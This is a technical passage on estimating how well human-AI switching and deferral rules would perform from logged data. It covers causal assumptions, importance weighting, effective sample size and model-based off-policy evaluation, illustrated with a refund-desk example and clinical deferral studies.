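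An evaluator can look for such gaps because the log records who acted even where it lacks the outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues used data on 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables per report, to fit a model that predicted whether call workers at a child-maltreatment hotline would send a report for investigation. Many of the reports that workers sent on were predictable with near certainty, but few of those they dismissed were. Only a small group of reports was therefore of a kind that workers would almost never investigate, so the log had outcomes for most kinds of case.

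Exchangeability and overlap can conflict. Suppose clerks take every angry customer and no calm ones. If the log omits mood, both controllers appear to have worked in the same state, so overlap looks fine but the comparison is wrong. If the log includes mood, the evaluator can see that the two controllers never handled the same kind of customer and that no comparison is possible. Good overlap in a log of voluntary takeovers may therefore mean that the log omits the clerks' reasons for stepping in, and those reasons may have been relevant to the outcome.

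### The human who receives the step

Consistency looks like a formality:

$$\text{if } \bar D = \bar d, \text{ then } Y = Y(\bar d).$$

The assumption is safe if clerks work at about the same pace as before, through a list that looks the same whichever rule put a case there. It fails if the way control arrives changes what the human does with it. Most evaluations of deferral assume no such change, because they collect human and machine answers separately and then combine them without observing an actual handover.

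Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians. Each treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 real patients, and decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases involved no AI. For the other six, one group saw all of an AI model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. Jabbour and colleagues then compared decisions on the conditions where the AI would have deferred:

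| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI defers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed a needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Gave an unneeded treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |

An evaluation from past data would have assumed that clinicians achieved the results in the first column whenever the AI deferred. The 7-point loss in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that it was not. They also rated the cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or haste could explain part of the increase.

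*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which the message helped. Participants judged whether an animal was present in 80 wildlife-camera photographs, all of which the AI had deferred on. They were told about the deferral for some images and not for others, and sometimes saw what the AI would have guessed. They were significantly more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its guess. Because the same kind of message increased missed treatments in hospital cases, an evaluator cannot correct old data with a standard adjustment for deferral. Even the direction of the effect depends on the task and the wording.

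Neither experiment involved taking over in the middle of a task, when the human also has to work out what is going on. Straitouri and colleagues simulated one possible consequence. Their human driver fails to see other cars at the moment of taking control, and their machine driver never sees stones. When the machine had trained only before the lapses began, the switching rule gave the human control to avoid a stone, and the human drove straight at a car. When the machine and the rule continued to train together with the lapsing driver, they learned to leave the machine in control in that situation. Straitouri and colleagues built the lapse into the simulation, so the result shows the harm inattention would cause but not how common it is.

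### Tasks that share a clerk

*A flexible Bayesian g-formula for causal survival analyses with time-dependent confounding* (2024) follows the common convention of counting the absence of interference between individuals as part of consistency. In shared control, the no-interference assumption deserves separate treatment because otherwise unrelated tasks compete for scarce human attention. Deferring one refund to a clerk doesn't affect the next if the clerk is always free, but if there is a queue, it makes someone else wait.

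A rule that defers more customers to a human can make them wait much longer. Suppose one clerk can handle ten customers an hour, and arrivals and handling times vary at random as in the simplest textbook queue. The average time until a deferred customer is finished is then one hour divided by the clerk's spare capacity in customers per hour. That is 12 minutes if the logged rule defers five customers an hour, and 60 minutes if the target rule defers nine. An evaluator who applies the logged customers' outcomes to the target rule will overrate it, even if the handovers in the log were decided at random.

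*To Defer or Not to Defer?* deals with this by adding the backlog to the state. If $B_t$ queries are waiting, $A_t$ is 1 when the system defers the current one, and the experts can finish $C_t$, then

$$B_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; B_t + A_t - C_t\}.$$

The best rule defers a query to an expert when the language model's accuracy at its confidence level for that query is below a threshold that depends on the experts' backlog and the time left. In a test on medical questions, ignoring the backlog did no harm when the experts finished each query before the next round, but it did harm when they were slower.

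Adding the backlog makes it harder to evaluate a rule from a log. Tasks are no longer independent, so each trajectory has to be a whole shift at the desk, and a log of 10,000 refunds may contain only 100 shifts. Overlap also falls, because the log contains few of the long queues that would be common under the new rule. In the example, a deferred customer finds nine or more people ahead 0.2% of the time under the old rule and 39% of the time under the new one.

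### What the recorded state has to include

The g-formula conditions on the full history, but after a dozen steps almost every history is unique. Evaluators therefore usually assume that the current state is sufficient:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid \bar s_t, \bar d_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, d_t),$$

and likewise for the outcome. A state that contains the whole conversation, the order record and the author of each entry may come close. A status field does not. In the kettle refund, "refund approved, money not yet sent" describes step 4 whoever did the approving, yet the machine often blocked the payment after a clerk's approval. If the log leaves out who approved the refund, the evaluator averages over two situations with different prospects, in proportions that the target rule would change.

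The state of the work at a handoff may not be enough to predict how well the handoff will go. Ganz and colleagues had a stronger model take over from a weaker GPT model. When they kept the weaker model's edited files but deleted the record of how it had produced them, the stronger model recovered 84% of the quality gap, compared with 36% when they kept both.

Human memory is harder to capture. Straitouri and colleagues assume for simplicity that the human reacts only to the current state, but a clerk who has already dealt with a customer twice today reacts to what she remembers as well as to what is on her screen.

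### Controllers that change

An evaluator wants to know how the target rule would perform from now on, but the log records how the machine and the people behaved in the past. A log from the spring may still apply in the summer if the shop keeps the same model version and the same clerks, but it may not if the supplier replaces the model in June.

A new model is best treated as a third controller that never acted in the log, so overlap fails at every step the target rule would give it. The clerk's records are still partly useful, because her success in a given state does not depend on which machine led there, provided the recorded state is sufficient. But a better machine will handle the easy half of her old cases, and her future work will come from states that were rare in the log.

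People may also respond differently to deferral as they gain experience. Deferral raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference. If it does, estimates from a log of the first month after launch will be wrong for deferral in the second year.

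### What data can and cannot check

Lin and colleagues write that exchangeability "cannot be empirically examined", and *Deep Bayesian Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes with a Long Follow-up Time* (2021) makes the same point about consistency. No log can confirm these assumptions, but an evaluator can sometimes detect that they fail. Suppose that, among conversations with identical records, the clerk's takeovers predict whether the customer had complained the year before. The takeovers cannot have caused those earlier complaints, so the clerk evidently knew something that the record lacks.

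| Condition | What the data can show | What has to come from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control depended only on the record | Takeovers that predict something the controller could not have influenced | How the switching works, or proof of a random draw |
| Overlap | How often each controller acted in each recorded state | Why the rare exceptions happened |
| Consistency | Different results from the same people after different kinds of handover | A trial of the new handover, with its real wording and workload |
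| No interference | Outcomes that vary with the backlog | Staffing under the target rule |
| Sufficient state | Earlier events that improve predictions from the current state | What each controller sees and remembers |
| Same controllers | Drift between early and late tasks, or a change of version | The supplier's plans and staff turnover |

Data can largely establish only one of the six assumptions, overlap, and only for the states in the log. The other five can pass every test in the middle column and still be false, because each test checks for one kind of failure.

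Parbhoo and colleagues propose that the evaluator first state the exact quantity to be estimated, then state the assumptions about the process, and only then ask whether the data determine the answer. If they don't, the evaluator can use the gap to decide what else to collect. A required field in which the clerk gives her reason for taking over might be enough to restore exchangeability, without a full trial of the new rule.

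In other cases a small experiment fills the gap. Parbhoo and colleagues use the effect of a treatment on the people who received it, which corresponds to the effect on the deferred. For a single-step task, the missing part is how the machine would have done on the deferred cases, and

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(M) \mid D=1] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(M)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid D=0]\,P(D=0)}{P(D=1)}.$$

The log supplies every term on the right except $\mathbb{E}[Y(M)]$, the machine's success rate on all cases. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 unlabeled cases lets the machine handle a random sample of new ones and it succeeds on 65%. The machine's success rate on the deferred cases must then have been $(65 - 0.5 \times 80)/0.5 = 50\%$. The human succeeded on 67% of them, so deferral gained 17 points. The calculation works whatever the human knew when she took those cases, as long as the new cases resemble the old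 ones.

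## How can logged trajectories be reweighted to stand for a different switching rule?

The g-formula requires an estimate of how each state leads to the next, which is hard to get when the next state is a customer's reply. Reweighting avoids the need for this estimate by keeping the recorded tasks and outcomes unchanged and weighting each task by how much more or less likely it would have been under the target rule than under the rule in use when it was logged.

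### What cancels in the ratio

The policy value is an average over all possible trajectories. Multiplying and dividing each term by its probability under the logging rule turns it into an average over the trajectories that the logging rule produces:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,Y(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_{\pi_0}(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_0}(\tau)}\,Y(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\,w(\tau)\,Y(\tau)\,\big].$$

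This requires overlap, because a trajectory that the logging rule never produces cannot stand for anything. The ratio $w(\tau)$ is the importance weight. Writing out both probabilities step by step, with $s_t$ including who acted last, gives

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(d_t \mid s_t)\; p_{d_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\pi_0(d_t \mid s_t)\; p_{d_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(d_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(d_t \mid s_t)}.$$

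The probabilities of the clerk's and the machine's actions cancel, as do those of the customers' reactions. An evaluator therefore needs only the probability that each rule would pick the recorded controller at each step. A step where the two rules give that controller the same probability contributes a factor of 1. If the shop changes only who decides on refunds after the return period, the weight of the kettle refund depends only on step 3.

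*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) points out that the weights also remain valid when the recorded state leaves out things that affect what comes next. For example, a status field is a poor summary of a conversation, but the weights are still right if both switching rules use only that field.

If the shop has replaced the machine as well, the machine's action probabilities no longer cancel. With $p_M$ for the old machine and $p'_M$ for the new one, the weight becomes

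$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(d_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(d_t \mid s_t)} \prod_{t:\, d_t = M} \frac{p'_M(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_M(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose the old machine asked for a photograph half the time in some state and the new one asks 80% of the time. A recorded step with a photograph request then gets an extra factor of 1.6, and a step without one gets 0.4. Guo and colleagues split the weight in the same way for agents that choose among sub-policies, each of which keeps control for several steps. If only one sub-policy has changed and it runs for three steps of a long task, only those three steps add to the variance. The old log can therefore provide some information about a new machine, provided the new machine does nothing that the old one never did, a condition that free-text replies almost never meet.

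### The easy and hard cases again

In the example of 1,000 cases, the logging rule assigned 20% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones to the human. If the target rule assigns every case to the human, each easy case the human handled gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each hard case the human handled gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The last column shows a rule that assigns only the hard cases to the human.

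| Recorded cases | Successes | Weight if the human takes all | Weight if the human takes only hard cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, easy | 95 of 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Human, hard | 240 of 400 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Machine, easy | 360 of 400 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Machine, hard | 40 of 100 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the weighted successes and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct success rates, 77.5% for the all-human rule and 75% for the other. Without the difficulty labels, the evaluator would know only that the human handled half of all cases. Every human case would then have a weight of 2, and the estimate for the all-human rule would again be the misleading 67%.

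### Three ways to average

Let $w_i$ be the weight of task $i$, $w_{i,1:t}$ the product of its ratios up to step $t$, and $r_{i,t}$ the part of its outcome that arises at step $t$. The three usual estimators are

$$\hat V_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i Y_i, \qquad \hat V_{\text{per-decision}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_t w_{i,1:t}\, r_{i,t}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{self-normalized}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

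The ordinary estimator is right on average, but a single estimate can be absurd. Suppose ten tasks in a log of 1,000 have a weight of 150 each and the rest have a weight of zero. If all ten succeeded, the estimated success rate is 150%.

The per-decision estimator weights each cost only by the ratios up to the step where that cost is incurred. A handover at step 9 can't affect a cost at step 3, and the later ratios average to 1, so dropping them removes noise without introducing bias. At the refund desk, this helps with the 4 euros the shop pays for each step a clerk handles, but not with the 20 euros lost on a wrongly refused refund, because that loss becomes known only at the end.

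Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes. In the example, the estimate would be 100%, which is at least possible. But it is biased in small samples, since with a single matching task it equals that task's outcome. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) presents these estimators and a version that normalizes the per-decision weights separately at each step. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues) compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, and that last version tended to be the most accurate of the four weighting estimators tested.

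### How many tasks really count

A weighted average over 10,000 tasks may rest on a handful of them. The effective sample size, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, indicates roughly how many equally weighted tasks would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the easy-and-hard example, it is 320 for the rule that gives everything to the human. It is higher, at 800, for the rule that gives her only the hard cases, because that rule is closer to what the log contains.

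Reweighting real logs can leave a very small effective sample. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used a South Korean stroke registry to compare a learned rule for prescribing anti-clotting drugs with the doctors' own choices. Even with only two decision steps and six possible treatments, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, far below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴, so the estimated probability of what the doctors had done for that patient was at most about one in a quadrillion. An event that rare should not turn up among 45,000 patients, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

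In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a deterministic treatment policy for sepsis, with a decision every four hours, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had nonzero weight, because only they had received exactly the treatments that the policy would have chosen. These patients stayed for 3.7 intervals on average, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short sequence is easier to match. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients matched.

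### Fifty steps

Suppose every task has 50 steps, the target rule is deterministic, and the logging rule picks the same controller as the target rule 80% of the time at each step. The chance that a whole trajectory matches the target rule is $0.8^{50}$, or about 1 in 70,000. A matching trajectory has a weight of about 70,000, and all others have a weight of 0. A log of 10,000 tasks contains 0.14 matches on average, so about 87% of such logs contain none. For those logs, the ordinary estimate is zero and the self-normalized estimate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. If exactly one task matches and it succeeded, the ordinary estimate of the success rate is about 700%.

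Guo and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the per-decision estimator can grow in proportion to $2^H$ for tasks of $H$ steps. The self-normalized version can also need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories to reduce its error by a constant factor. Accuracy also depends on how much the logged and evaluated rules differ at each step. Voloshin and colleagues started from short tasks with similar rules, then increased the largest possible weight in two ways. Lengthening the tasks made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while making the rules differ more at each step made them about 100 times less accurate.

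Switching rules often have a structure that helps. A rule that can go back and forth freely has $2^{50}$ possible sequences of controllers, but a rule that hands over at most once, for good, has only 51. Suppose the logging rule hands over with a 5% chance at each step. Then 10,000 logs contain many matches even for a deterministic target:

| Target rule | Matching tasks in 10,000 | Weight of each |
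| --- | --- | --- |
| Never hand over | about 770 | 13 |
| Hand over at step 1 | 500 | 20 |
| Hand over at step 20 | about 190 | 53 |
| Hand over at step 50 | about 40 | 247 |

A more realistic target rule, such as handing over when the customer first mentions a lawyer, would switch at different steps in different tasks, and its match rate would be in between.

The 770 matches for "never hand over" can still mislead if the chance of a handover varies. Suppose half of the 10,000 tasks go smoothly, with a 2% chance of a handover at each step, and the other half are troubled, with a 15% chance. On average, the log then contains about 1,820 smooth tasks without a handover but only 1.5 troubled ones. The correct weight for each of those troubled tasks is about 3,400, to make up for the missing ones. However, 23% of such logs contain no troubled tasks without a handover, so the self-normalized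 estimate describes only smooth tasks and makes the machine look better on its own than it is. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern in the sepsis data, where a policy of never treating anyone appeared to beat all the others, including the doctors'. The only patients who counted towards that policy's estimate were those whom doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill at the start.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing rules that differ less from the logged one. If the target rule raises the handover chance from 5% to 6% per step, all weights lie between 0.59 and 1.2, and the effective sample size is about 9,700 out of 10,000. If it raises the chance to 10%, the effective sample size is still about 7,400. Gottesman and colleagues also recommend evaluating policies that are close to current practice and that leave some probability on more than one action.

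More tasks also match when the rules decide less often. If both rules choose a controller only every fifth step, a 50-step task has ten decisions, and at 80% agreement about 1,070 of 10,000 tasks match, compared with an average of 0.14 when they choose at every step. Guo and colleagues tested this in a simulated taxi game, where the squared error of the evaluation was about a tenth as large for policies that committed to three steps at a time as for policies that chose at every step.

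An evaluator can also leave some steps out of the weight. At the refund desk, it may make no difference who looks up the customer's account, in which case the ratio for that step adds only noise. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens, 2022) drops the ratios for selected states and reports lower variance and better accuracy in four simulated domains. However, dropping a step that matters introduces bias, and it is hard to tell from a small log which steps matter.

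### Weighting the action instead of the controller

If clerks always handled a certain kind of step, reweighting the log by who had control cannot show what the machine would have achieved there. But the clerks may have taken the same actions the machine would have, in different proportions.

Suppose that in some state the human picks action A half the time and B half the time, while the machine would pick A 70% of the time. To make the human's steps stand for the machine's, each recorded A gets a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each B a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40%, the human's success rate is 60%, and the weighted average is 68%, which is what the machine would achieve. In general, the ratio at each step becomes

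$$\frac{\pi(H \mid s)\,p_H(a \mid s) + \pi(M \mid s)\,p_M(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(H \mid s)\,p_H(a \mid s) + \pi_0(M \mid s)\,p_M(a \mid s)}.$$

Weighting actions instead of controllers can supply overlap when the logged switching rule was deterministic, and it reduces the variance when the rule was not. Suppose the action probabilities are the same as before, the logging rule tosses a fair coin to pick the controller, and the target rule always picks the machine. Controller weights are then 0 or 2, so half the sample is lost at every step. Action weights are 1.17 for A and 0.75 for B, which keeps 96% of the effective sample size at each step. Over 50 steps, 10,000 tasks have an effective sample size of about 1,300 with action weights, whereas with controller weights the expected number of matching tasks is practically zero. Even with action weights, the effective sample size would be only about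 6 if the human had taken all 50 steps in the log.

Weighting by action requires more knowledge than weighting by controller, because the evaluator must know how often each controller would pick each action in each state. For the machine, the shop can restore saved states and query it repeatedly, and 100 queries give a percentage like the 70% above with a standard error of about 5 points. For the clerks, these frequencies have to come from the log. Every action the machine might take must also be one that clerks sometimes took.

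The outcome must also depend on the action and not on who took it, as Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume. The evaluator can account for the costs of labor and switching separately, since the shop knows them. The condition failed in the kettle refund because the machine often blocked payments that a clerk had approved in her own words, so "approves the refund" was a different action depending on who took it.

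The human's choice between A and B must also not depend on anything outside the record. Suppose half of the customers are honest, and the clerk can tell which ones from their voices. She grants refunds only to the honest customers, so all her decisions are right. The machine, which cannot hear the voices, would grant 70% of requests regardless of honesty and be right half the time. Weighting her grants by 1.4 and her refusals by 0.6 would give the machine an estimated success rate of 100%, because every recorded action was a success. Weights on controllers avoid this problem because the clerk's ability to judge voices is part of the effect of handing her the step. They require only that the choice of controller did not depend on the voices.

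### Weighting the states a rule reaches

A trajectory weight keeps track of how a task got where it is, even when that no longer matters. Liu and colleagues weight single steps instead, according to how often each rule reaches the state in question:

$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi(d \mid s)}{\pi_0(d \mid s)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of steps that rule $\pi$ spends in state $s$. They illustrate the gain with an agent that moves around a circle of states. The logging policy mostly moves clockwise and the target policy mostly counterclockwise, with the same probabilities reversed. Trajectory weights vary more and more as the walk gets longer. But both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the first ratio is 1 and the weight never involves more than one step.

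Nobody has data from the target rule, so $d_\pi$ can't be calculated directly. The method relies instead on a balance condition, which requires the weight of a state to equal the average weight of the steps that led to it. In the two-step refund conversation from the previous section, a coin decided who opened. Out of 1,000 conversations, 350 reached the second step with an angry customer, 250 of them after the machine opened and 100 after the clerk did. If the target rule has the clerk open every conversation, the first group has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of 2. The average is 200/350, or 0.57, so angry customers should count for about half as much as in the log. Calm customers get a weight of 800/650, or 1.23.

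If the machine always finishes under the target rule, both kinds of weight give the correct success rate of 80%. Trajectory weights use only conversations that the clerk opened and the machine finished, which gives an effective sample size of 250. State weights also use conversations that the machine both opened and finished, because they treat calm customers alike regardless of who opened. This raises the effective sample size to 555.

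For larger problems, Liu and colleagues search for the weights that come closest to satisfying the balance condition across a large family of test functions. In a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, a pendulum task and a traffic simulator, their estimates were generally better than those from trajectory and per-decision weights. In the taxi simulation, their estimates also improved as the recorded trajectories got longer. Voloshin and colleagues also found the method much better than ordinary weighting over long horizons, but less reliable when the state was an image.

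State weights again require the assumption that the recorded state captures everything in the history that affects what happens next. If calm customers are more likely to complain later when the machine, rather than the clerk, opened the conversation, treating both groups as the same state gives the wrong answer. An evaluator can guard against this by adding more history to the state, but *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that this raises the variance in large samples. With the full history included, the method becomes per-decision weighting.

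### Pooling logs from several rules

When a shop changes its switching rule, the logs from before and after can together provide overlap that neither has alone. Suppose the software called a clerk for confidence scores below 0.6 in the spring and below 0.8 in the summer. For scores between 0.6 and 0.8, the software handled the spring cases and the clerk handled the summer ones. For single-step tasks, the combined logs are enough to evaluate any threshold in that range.

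Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, study how to combine such logs. If a share $\rho_k$ of the records comes from rule $\pi_k$, the evaluator can divide by the pooled probability

$$\pi_*(d \mid s) = \sum_k \rho_k\, \pi_k(d \mid s),$$

which requires overlap only in the combined data. The alternative is to calculate one estimate per log and average them, which requires overlap in each log and is usually less precise. Take two logs of 500 cases, one from a rule that called the human 10% of the time and one from a rule that called her 90% of the time, and a target rule that always calls her. With separate weights of 10 and 1.11, the effective sample size is 180. The pooled probability is 50%, so every human case weighs 2, and the effective sample size is 500.

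Averaging the separate estimates works better when the more precise log counts for more, but whether that average then outperforms the pooled weights depends on the data. Kallus and colleagues show that a doubly robust estimator, which adds an outcome model to the pooled weights, is at least as precise as either method in large samples. They also prove that knowing which rule produced each record does not lower the best achievable variance.

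For tasks with several steps, the evaluator has to pool the probabilities of whole histories, because each task ran under one rule from start to finish:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\prod_t \pi(d_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_k \rho_k \prod_t \pi_k(d_t \mid s_t)}.$$

This can undo the gain in overlap. If a task has a score of 0.65 at the first step and 0.75 at the second, a threshold of 0.7 would give the first step to the clerk and the second to the machine. The spring rule would have given both steps to the machine and the summer rule both to the clerk, so no log contains that history. State weights can still combine the clerk's summer steps with the machine's spring steps if the state is sufficient.

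In the shop's case, the season determined whether a clerk or the machine acted. The comparison therefore relies on the assumption that clerks, machine and customers were the same in both seasons. If a batch of faulty kettles arrived in the summer, the clerk will look worse than she is.

### Recorded or estimated probabilities

When people decide for themselves whether to take over, the evaluator has to estimate the probability of each handover. Software that randomizes handovers can record the exact probabilities, but using estimated ones instead often gives better results.

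Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, replaced the logging rule's true probabilities with the frequencies observed in the same log. In a simulated grid world, this lowered the error of every weighting method they tried. It helps because chance rarely distributes cases exactly as intended. Suppose the logging rule gives the human each easy case with a probability of 20%, but she happens to get 120 of the 500 easy cases instead of 100, and succeeds on 114. Weighting each success by 5, the inverse of the true probability, gives 570 successes in 500 cases. The observed frequency of 24% gives a weight of 4.17 and 475 successes, or 95%, which is her actual success rate on the 120 cases. Frequencies from a separate log cannot correct for chance variation in this one, and in the experiments they gave less accurate results than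 the true probabilities.

Hanna and colleagues show that the estimate approaches the correct value as the log grows, provided the fitted model can represent the true rule, but is biased in small logs. Zhou and colleagues explain that estimating the probabilities lowers the variance in large samples because it works like adding a simple outcome model, but their bound on the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps. Using a longer history to estimate the probabilities further lowers the variance of ordinary and per-decision estimates but increases the bias.

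Small errors in the probabilities also compound over the steps. If the logging rule agrees with the target rule 80% of the time and the evaluator estimates 78%, the weight of a matching 50-step trajectory is 3.5 times too large. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) contains an example in which the resulting bias grows exponentially with the number of steps. Self-normalizing cancels an error that is the same for every task, but not one that is larger for angry customers than for calm ones.

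A shop that randomizes its handovers should record the probabilities, even if the evaluator later replaces them with frequencies from the log. The recorded probabilities show which information the rule used, and a fitted model that leaves out any of that information can be wrong no matter how large the log is.

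## How can a model fill in what the other controller would have done?

Reweighting wastes much of a log because it ignores a task's final outcome once the task departs from a deterministic target rule. An evaluator can use more of the data by fitting an outcome model, which predicts what follows when a given controller acts in a given state. The model's predictions then fill in the results missing from the log.

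### Working backwards from the last step

In the two-step refund conversations described earlier, a coin flip determines who opens. Suppose the target rule instead has the machine open every conversation and brings in the clerk only for angry customers. The evaluator starts at the last step and calculates the success rate for each mood and controller. The machine succeeds with 90% of calm customers and the clerk with 60% of angry ones, so these are the expected success rates from the second step under the target rule.

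The evaluator then goes back one step and replaces each conversation's recorded outcome with one of these two values, regardless of who finished it. Half of the conversations that the machine opened led to an angry customer, so their new values average 75%, the same policy value that the g-formula gives. A conversation that the machine opened, and then finished after the customer became angry, still counts because it helps show how often the machine's opening makes people angry.

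For longer tasks, the evaluator repeats two operations from the last step to the first:

$$\hat V_t(s) = \sum_d \pi(d \mid s)\,\hat Q_t(s,d), \qquad \hat Q_{t-1}(s,d) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{t-1} + \hat V_t(s_t) \mid s_{t-1}=s,\; d_{t-1}=d\,\big].$$

Fitted Q-evaluation averages a model's predictions under the target rule and uses that average as part of the regression target. The estimate is the mean of $\hat V_1$, the average at the first time step, over the recorded starting states.

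*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates the gain over trajectory weights with a task that has one state and two actions. Suppose a fair coin picks the controller at each of 50 steps, and the target rule always picks the machine. Only about one trajectory in 10¹⁵ matches the target rule at every step, so trajectory weights are useless. But 10,000 tasks contain about 250,000 machine steps in that state, enough to estimate the cost of a machine step precisely. The gain depends on the recorded state being sufficient, which trajectory weights do not require.

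Fitted evaluation still needs data on each controller in the states that matter. In the earlier log with 5,000 troubled tasks and a 15% chance of a handover at each step, the machine takes step 10 in about 980 of them, step 30 in about 38, and step 50 in one or two. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) gives a version in which each regression pools steps from all points in the task. Pooling would provide about 28,000 machine steps in troubled tasks, but it assumes that a machine step has the same effect late in the task as early on.

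A regression also returns a number where it has no data. Suppose that, under the earlier rule with a fixed threshold of 0.6, the clerk's success rate rose from 60% at a confidence score of 0.2 to 70% at 0.5. A straight line through those points predicts 80% at 0.8, but the log has no cases the clerk handled at that score to check the prediction against.

Errors can also build up as the procedure works backward. The regression has to fit a target at every step, and a switching rule can make those targets hard to fit. With a threshold of 0.6, $\hat V_t$ jumps from the clerk's predicted result to the machine's at a score of 0.6. If scores change little between steps, the regression for the previous step has to reproduce that jump. A straight line cannot, and its error enters the next target. Jiang and Xie point out that a family of functions may contain the true answer and still be inadequate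 for this reason. A stronger condition, Bellman completeness, requires the family to represent every target the procedure can generate. According to *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025), this condition roughly keeps approximation errors from multiplying across steps.

Even if errors only add up, 50 regressions that are each half a point too high make the final estimate 25 points too high. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) reweights the regressions towards the states that the target policy visits. Its error bound multiplies the penalty for incompleteness by the error in those weights, so completeness matters less when the weights are accurate.

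### Simulating the task instead

An evaluator can also build separate models of what the clerk does in each state, what the machine does, and how the environment responds to an action. To estimate a policy's value, the evaluator starts from a recorded first state, lets the target rule pick a controller, draws an action and a next state from the models, and repeats these steps until the trajectory ends. The estimate is the average return over thousands of such runs.

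The same three models work for any target rule, whereas fitted evaluation needs new regressions for each rule. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that fitting these regressions can take more computing time than learning the policy did. The two approaches give the same answer if there are few enough states to count every combination. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that they also agree for linear models.

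Fitted evaluation and simulation go wrong in different ways when one controller is rare. If clerks seldom handled some state, fitted evaluation has few outcomes to learn from. A simulation can use the machine's approvals to learn how customers react to an approval, and needs the clerk's steps only to estimate how often she approves. If the machine is the rare one, the shop can query it for its actions. But if the machine offers vouchers and clerks never did, the environment model has to extrapolate how customers respond to a voucher. Such a simulation also assumes that an approval has the same effect whoever gives it, which was false in the kettle refund.

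Small errors in a simulation compound over many steps. If a calm customer has a 2% chance of becoming angry at each step, 36% of customers are still calm after 50 steps, but a model that uses 1% would predict 61%. In the comparison by Voloshin and colleagues, learned environment models did well with few states and plenty of data but tended to do poorly in complex tasks. They could be among the worst of the direct methods, which predict results instead of mainly reweighting logged ones. Fitted evaluation, another direct method, was among the best, especially when data were limited.

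Learned simulators have improved since then and now include video models for robots and language models that play the customer. In robotics, researchers can check them against known success rates. *PrimeSim* (2026) uses a learned model to predict what a robot's camera will show after each action. It compares eight policies, run from the same 300 starting positions, in this model and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator. The learned model ranked all eight correctly, and its success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. Another learned model was off by 8.3 points on average and underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

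*WorldGym* (2025) reports an error in the opposite direction. Adding random noise to a policy's actions, so that they no longer resembled the training data, made the learned model significantly overrate the policy, although it still ranked the noisier versions lower. This error is more worrying for shared control, because a new switching rule creates situations that are rare in the log.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few real ones to correct such errors. For instance, if the simulated success rate is 80% overall, but is 6 points too high on the tasks that the evaluator also ran for real, the corrected estimate is 74%.

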